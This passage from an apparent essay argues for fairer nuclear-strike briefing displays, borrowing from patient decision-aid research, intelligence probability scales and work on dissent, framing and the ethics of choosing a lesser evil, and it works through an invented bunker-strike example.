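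Medical research offers some support for listing "do not launch" as an option. *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration* (Stacey and Volk, 2021) reports that patients had fewer hysterectomies and fewer operations for slipped discs when they knew about alternatives to surgery. These patients were given information about the alternatives as well as reminded that they existed, so listing "do not launch" without explaining it might have less effect.

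Even in medicine, many patient decision aids list inaction as an option without describing its consequences. Hoffmann, Beckhaus and Del Mar (2021), in *What happens if I do nothing?*, examined 471 aids and found that 270 included an option such as watchful waiting. Of these, 99 gave numbers for its consequences and another 77 could have done so but didn't. If a war briefing made the same omission, a leader might assume that holding back would do no harm, or that it would mean certain defeat.

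Refusing to strike and waiting for better information are also different choices. Gheondea-Eladi (2019), in *Patient decision aids*, found that aids often lumped several options together under "do not do". In the bunker example, suppose there is a 60% chance that the commanders are inside, and a satellite could settle the question in six hours. If the army's 9,000 expected deaths are spread evenly over 90 days, it will lose about 25 soldiers during those six hours. An immediate strike has a 40% chance of killing 218,000 people when the commanders are not in the bunker. The commanders could also leave during the wait, and the briefing should estimate that risk too.

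Including the option of not acting can make a briefing less clear. Griffith, Fichter and colleagues (2008), in *Should a colon cancer screening decision aid include the option of no testing?*, showed 106 adults one of two videos. One video included a man explaining why he had decided against screening and a second man explaining why he had chosen it. Viewers found this video less slanted towards screening but less clear, and gave it a lower overall rating (3.5 against 3.8 out of 5). Interest in screening did not differ between the two groups. The trial was small and not randomised. Both videos told viewers that they could decline screening, so the trial tested the effect of hearing someone argue for refusal more than the effect of listing refusal as an option.

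### Counting everyone on one scale

"84% fewer deaths" makes the smaller strike look good by comparing it with the larger one. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013) reviewed the evidence on such figures for designers of decision aids. It found that relative changes tend to make a benefit look bigger and reduce understanding, and recommended giving the absolute risk for each option. In the bunker example, the display would show the estimate of 218,000 deaths.

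Trevena and colleagues also advise using the same denominator throughout. Percentages can mislead when the groups differ in size. If 9,000 of 150,000 soldiers die, and 241,000 of the 4 million people on the enemy side die, each side loses about 6%. A chart of percentages would show two equal bars, although one represents about 27 times as many deaths. Counts of people avoid this problem, as long as they cover the same period.

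The medical standards also call for positive and negative wording together, such as survival and death rates, according to *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials*. Printing both should weaken the framing effect, though it doubles the number of figures. The word "survivors" can mislead because it includes the injured, who would number 262,000 in the strike on the bunker, so the injured need a separate row.

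Pictures may help with numbers this large. Trevena and colleagues found that arrays of small icons can reduce framing effects and help people who are weak at arithmetic, although people who read graphs poorly may do better with numbers alone. If each icon represented 1,000 deaths, the display would need 9 icons for the soldiers at risk and 218 for the people killed by the strike. The larger strike would need 1,400, too many to take in at a glance, so bars would probably work better. Nobody appears to have tested whether icons reduce psychic numbing in a choice about nuclear weapons.

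### Stating the chance of failure

The 80% in the first display drops to 48% after accounting for the 60% chance that the commanders are inside. If planners think the enemy has a 50% chance of giving up after losing them, the chance that the strike stops the fighting falls to 24%. A fair briefing would show both the 24% chance of success and the 76% chance of failure.

Describing an option's chances in words can hide how likely it is to fail. In 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told John F. Kennedy that a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair" chance of success. General David Gray, who led the review, had meant roughly three chances in ten. Kennedy approved the invasion and it failed. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman et al., 2018) notes that sixteen years later, Gray was still troubled that he had not insisted on numbers.

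American intelligence agencies now have a standard vocabulary. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ICD 203*, a directive on analytic standards, gives each phrase a range of probabilities, which *ICD 203 Seven-Point Probability Scale* (2026) lists:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
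| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

A shared vocabulary works only if readers know it, and people typically read "unlikely" as a lower chance than the official range allows. Ho and colleagues (2017) tested vocabularies based on how people use such words, and found that readers understood them better than the official ones used by American and British intelligence agencies. Printing the number beside the phrase would be even simpler.

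Friedman and colleagues examined 888,328 forecasts of world events and found that rounding them into bands like those in the official scale consistently made them less accurate. Some analysts, however, think the scale is already too fine. A former analyst wrote in The Cipher Brief that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points, and that only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments they had handled used the scale. Precise figures are therefore worth having from forecasters with a tested record, but a wide range is more honest for one analyst's guess about an enemy's will to fight.

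### Uncertainty and missing consequences

A leader learns different things from a range and a confidence level. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) point out in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that "confidence" can refer to the reliability of the evidence, how much reasonable people disagree, or how much an estimate could change with new information. Only the last bears directly on whether to wait. A leader who reads "60%, from one informant, and a satellite image in six hours could settle it" has a reason to pause that "60%, low confidence" does not provide.

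The US intelligence community's October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which was badly wrong, used confidence language without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University. Congress later required reviewers to check whether intelligence reports properly express uncertainty, and the 2007 directive required analysts to explain the basis for their confidence.

Presenting casualty estimates as ranges has a drawback. Trevena and colleagues report that showing patients the uncertainty in a risk estimate barely changed how large they thought the risk was but made them more worried. Other research in the same review found that people tend to avoid options with unknown odds. A briefing that gave a range only for waiting and a single figure for the strike could make the strike look safer. Every option therefore needs a range, including the options planners have studied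 least.

A list of what the estimate leaves out is easy to add, and it would have helped the senators who questioned James Schlesinger's low estimate of deaths in 1974. The list should be specific enough that the leader knows what to ask about, for example "excludes deaths from fire, which could double the total" rather than "other effects possible". The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) described US Strategic Command's capability for analysing the risk of nuclear war as partial and focused on military objectives, so consequences outside those objectives are likely candidates for the list.

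A harm mentioned only in a footnote will probably influence a leader less than one with a figure in the table. If planners can estimate even a rough range for that harm, they should put it in the table.

### A fairer display

The revised summary uses the same invented facts. It assumes that if the fighting continues after a strike, it will be as deadly as it would have been without one.

| Over the next 90 days | No nuclear strike now; check the bunker again in six hours | Nuclear strike on the bunker | Nuclear strikes on the bunker and four bases |
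|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy stops fighting / fights on | About 0% / 100% | 24% / 76% | 40% / 60% |
| Our 150,000 soldiers | 9,000 die, 141,000 survive | 6,800 die, 143,200 survive | 5,400 die, 144,600 survive |
| 4 million people on the enemy side | 30,000 die, 3.97 million survive | 241,000 die, 3.76 million survive | 1.42 million die, 2.58 million survive |
| Injured on both sides | 90,000 | 330,000 | 1.75 million |
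| Range for deaths on both sides | 20,000–80,000 | 130,000–450,000 | 800,000–2.5 million |
| Enemy uses a nuclear weapon | 1–5% | 20–45% | 45–55% |
| Extra deaths on our side if it does | 100,000 or more | 100,000 or more | 100,000 or more |
| Not counted | Later hunger and disease; commanders may leave the bunker | Fire, fallout, hunger; nuclear use by other states | Fire, fallout, hunger; nuclear use by other states |

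The smaller strike's name no longer includes "precision", and both strikes are now labelled nuclear. "Saves up to 9,000" is now an average of 2,200 lives saved, because the strike would probably fail to stop the war. The option without a nuclear strike now includes 30,000 deaths on the enemy side, which were left out of the first display and whose omission would make restraint look less deadly than it is.

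The row on enemy nuclear use matters most. Striking the bunker raises the chance of a nuclear attack on the leader's own side by at least 15 percentage points. If that attack would kill 100,000 people, the strike adds at least 15,000 expected deaths on that side, compared with 2,200 soldiers saved, so even a leader who ignored foreign deaths would have reason to hold back.

Those results depend on the invented numbers, and a fair layout should be able to favour either option. If the enemy were about to fire at a city and a strike could probably stop it, the same rows would show far more deaths under "no nuclear strike now", and the table would favour striking.

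The table is also much harder to read than the first one because it has eight rows instead of three short lines. It still combines waiting and refusing in one column, although a leader who waits to check the bunker again may strike afterwards. A fourth column for ruling out nuclear use altogether would fix that, but it would add more figures.

### Asking for a judgement before showing the machine's

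People who write down their own answer before seeing the AI's have something to compare it with. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several designs that made people think before relying on an AI, including one that asked for their own answer first. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance on wrong advice more than explanations from the AI did, but people liked them less.

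Answering before seeing an AI's advice can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who gave a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether the AI was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

The person who answers first should therefore have a basis for the answer. An analyst can estimate how many people live near the bunker before seeing the software's figure, and a large gap between the two would be a reason to check both. A president has no independent way to estimate deaths from a blast, but can usefully record a value judgement beforehand, such as how many foreign civilians' deaths would be too many to accept to save 1,000 soldiers.

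### Settling values before a crisis

Keeney, Gregory and Slovic (2025), in *Proactively Planning for Possible Future Crises*, argue that governments should do much of this work in advance. They propose that governments identify the decisions a crisis will bring, agree on the objectives, and generate alternatives that could meet them. They note that these methods are familiar from decision analysis, but that governments have rarely used them to prepare for decisions they will have to make quickly.

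The Conversation's *Anticipating Canada's crisis response decisions can save critical time* explains the same approach with examples from wildfires and the COVID-19 pandemic. Planners begin the problem statement with "decide" so that all agencies work on the same choice, because a vague aim such as "reduce property damage" lets them solve different problems. They find the objectives by repeatedly asking why something matters. They develop alternatives by looking for an action that does well on each objective separately, then on pairs of objectives, and finally trying to combine the best parts.

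For the war in the example, the statement might be "decide whether to use a nuclear weapon in the next six hours and, if not, when to reconsider". Planners might say that the bunker matters "because its commanders direct the offensive", and that the offensive matters "because our army could be surrounded". A planner might then propose withdrawing the army, an option that appears in neither display. Finding such options is the main advantage of starting with objectives, because planners who start with a list of targets will mostly produce different ways to strike them.

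The evidence for this method comes from case studies, not trials, and a leader in a crisis may reject an answer they accepted in a seminar. Recording the earlier answer still helps, because the leader then has to notice the change and explain it. Slovic (2023) asks whether presidents should be trained in decision-making, as people are in other skills. A new president could at least practise with the display to learn its layout before a real crisis.

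### Recommendations and dissent

*Empowering patients in decision‐making in radiation oncology* explains that patient decision aids, by definition, do not advise people to choose one option over another. This is partly because advice can strongly influence people's choices. In *The Role of Physicians' Recommendations in Medical Treatment Decisions* (2002), Andrea Gurmankin and colleagues found that a doctor's recommendation could lead people to choose a treatment that was worse for them and that they would not otherwise have preferred. Advice from an assistant also changed nearly half of the cadets' choices about which deaths to accept in an imaginary war.

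But a leader will ask "What would you do?", and an adviser who refuses to answer may be useless or may steer the choice in less obvious ways, such as through the order of the list. As a compromise, software could rank the options under several stated values. In the example, the larger strike ranks first if the leader counts only soldiers' deaths and ignores a nuclear reply, but launching no nuclear strike ranks first if the leader includes that reply or counts everyone equally. Human advisers can then say which values they hold and argue for them. This makes the moral choice visible, though researchers would have to test whether leaders read past the ranking they like best.

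There is a good case for building dissent into the process, because people under pressure tend to settle on one plan. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* calls for mandatory structured dissent. Daniel Post, one of its authors and a former nuclear strike adviser, told the Nuclear Threat Initiative in *The Human Biases Behind Nuclear Decisions* that procedures could require a president to consult widely before any non-urgent nuclear use.

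In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a person who really disagreed did more to stimulate good solutions than someone assigned to disagree. An assigned dissenter can even reassure the majority. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy in the White House, described how colleagues of George Ball, the undersecretary of state, regularly invited him to voice his opposition to escalation. They felt they had heard the other side, and the escalation continued.

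A rule could require the briefing to include the view of the senior official who most opposes the favoured option, in that person's own words and at the same length as the case in favour. If nobody objected, a language model could draft the opposing case, but this would also be role-play. The model could make that case seem stronger just by producing more text, so the length limit matters for both sides.

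### When there are only fifteen minutes

Few leaders could absorb eight rows of figures after a missile warning. Trevena and colleagues note that time pressure and stress make numbers harder to use, even for people who are good with them. In the Cochrane review, using a decision aid during a consultation lengthened it by an average of 1.5 minutes. That matters little in a clinic, but it would take up a tenth of the time for a leader with fifteen minutes to decide, and a quarter for one with the six minutes Ronald Reagan expected.

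The same review found that consultations were not clearly longer or shorter when patients used the aid beforehand. This is a good reason to do the detailed work in advance and keep a shorter page for a missile warning. That page would need to show the option to wait, the estimated deaths on all sides, the chance that the warning is false, and what forces would survive if the leader waited. Most of the other rows can be left for crises that last days.

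Making a decision aid available is not enough. *Parental involvement in neonatal decision-making*, a review of decisions about newborns in intensive care, found that staff often made little use of such aids, or handed them over without explanation or protected time for questions. The aids improved knowledge more than they changed choices. A fair display of strike options in a briefcase would probably do no better if nobody had practised using it.

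Governments could also give leaders more time. The campaign group Global Zero (*At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR*) wants states to stop planning to launch on warning and to take missiles off high alert. These changes would improve decisions more than any briefing layout, but they require a change in strategy that the nuclear powers have so far resisted, whereas a government could redesign a briefing on its own and in secret.

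### Vivid suffering can provoke revenge

In *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War*, Post, Slovic and McDermott recommend making the consequences of each option as vivid as possible to counter psychic numbing. But when they asked a military sample to imagine a major attack on the United States, 89% expected to feel high levels of anger and only 29% high levels of fear. They explain that fear tends to make people avoid risks, while anger makes them more willing to take them. Film of burned American sailors could therefore encourage a strike, even if film of a burned foreign city could discourage one.

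Medical studies confirm that stories change people's choices, sometimes for the worse. All 13 studies in the review *Do personal stories make patient decision aids more effective?* found that a patient's story altered people's judgements or decisions. In an experiment that Trevena and colleagues describe, 58% of people chose heart bypass surgery, the more effective treatment, when they read no testimonials, compared with 37% when the testimonials reflected the true success rate. *Features of Computer-Based Decision Aids* found that patients' stories lowered the quality of decisions.

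Icons may reduce the influence of anecdotes. In another experiment that Trevena and colleagues review, anecdotes no longer significantly affected choices between heart treatments when icons reinforced the statistics. A crisis briefing should therefore use icons and leave films and personal accounts for training, where leaders have time to recover from them. If a briefing does include an account of one side's suffering, it should include a comparable one from the other side.

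### Would a visible no-launch option weaken deterrence?

Weiner sees "no harm" in requiring the option, but supporters of nuclear deterrence have a reason to disagree. The Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Planning for Pandemics and Large-Scale Nuclear War* says that states write detailed plans for nuclear war to deter enemies from attacking. If a rival learns that an American president will see "do not launch" in large type, it may think an attack is more likely to go unanswered. Allies who depend on American protection might also worry.

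For the United States, this objection is weak. Rivals already know that a president can refuse to launch, and strike briefings are secret. A president who chooses "Do not launch now" over launching on warning gives up the chance to use vulnerable missiles, but can still retaliate the next day because missile submarines at sea would survive a first strike. The objection is stronger for a country whose few weapons an attack could destroy, because waiting may leave it unable to retaliate.

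A visible pause could also make an attack less likely. A rival who fears that the United States might launch on a false alarm has a reason to strike first in a crisis. Evidence that American procedures favour checking warnings would reduce that fear. No experiment appears to have tested how foreign leaders would react. Governments could limit the risk by requiring the option to pause but not publicising its wording.

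### Who answers for the layout

Every display must list the options in some order, cover some period and use some unit, and each of these can influence the choice. The fairer table lists restraint first, which may favour restraint. Counting deaths over 90 days leaves out a famine in the following year, but extending the count to ten years would add guesses about wars that may never happen. *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids* found little clarity about what counts as balance, even though patient decision aids are required to be balanced.

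Medicine has dealt with this partly by agreeing on minimum standards. Stacey and Volk describe how 127 people from 16 countries voted on which features a decision aid must have to avoid a risk of harmful bias. Developers should also disclose conflicts of interest under the standards. Washington State began certifying aids against these criteria in 2016 and gives clinicians who use certified ones extra legal protection.

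A government could adopt similar rules for military displays. A named official who works for neither the command that would carry out the strike nor the company that sells the software would approve the template and any change to it. The layout still would not be neutral, but the official would have to defend it. The system would also save the exact page the leader saw, so that investigators could later check whether the estimates were right. This matters because, according to Friedman, most national security bureaucracies do not systematically collect the data they would need to correct their biases.

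### Calling an option least bad without calling it good

Ranking only compares options, so the one ranked first can still be terrible. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients may be right to give it to the one more likely to live. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *Ethical Consistency* (1965) that in conflicts like this, the claim a person does not act on does not disappear. The second patient still had a claim to treatment, and it makes sense for the doctor to regret not meeting it, even if the choice was right.

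An adviser can apply the same reasoning by writing "fewest expected deaths of the options listed" instead of "best option", because labels affect how people use numbers. Trevena and colleagues report that calling a test result "abnormal" changed people's intentions more than the number alone did. A green box marked "optimal" around a strike that kills 218,000 people could have a similar effect. The adviser should also state what decision-makers would owe afterward, such as medical help for survivors and an honest public count of the dead.

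*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* quotes Hannah Arendt's warning that people who choose the lesser evil "forget very quickly that they chose evil". She was writing in 1964 about Germans who had kept their posts under the Nazis and said they had stayed to prevent something worse. She thought the regime used a series of lesser evils to accustom officials to evil itself. A leader who has accepted one "limited" strike may likewise find the next one easier to approve, so the adviser should describe each new strike in full and compare it with no strike as well as with the last one.

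Some philosophers think that certain acts should never be ranked against other options. Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Mr Truman's Degree* (1956) that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is always murder, however many lives it saves. An adviser who agrees should call a strike that does this impermissible, not just rank it low. The laws of war require something similar, since an unlawful attack remains unlawful even when the alternative is worse.

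Anscombe also blamed the Allies' demand for Japan's unconditional surrender for making an invasion seem the only alternative to the bomb. An adviser whose options are all appalling can ask whether an aim of the current war has ruled out other options, and whether the leader would change that aim.
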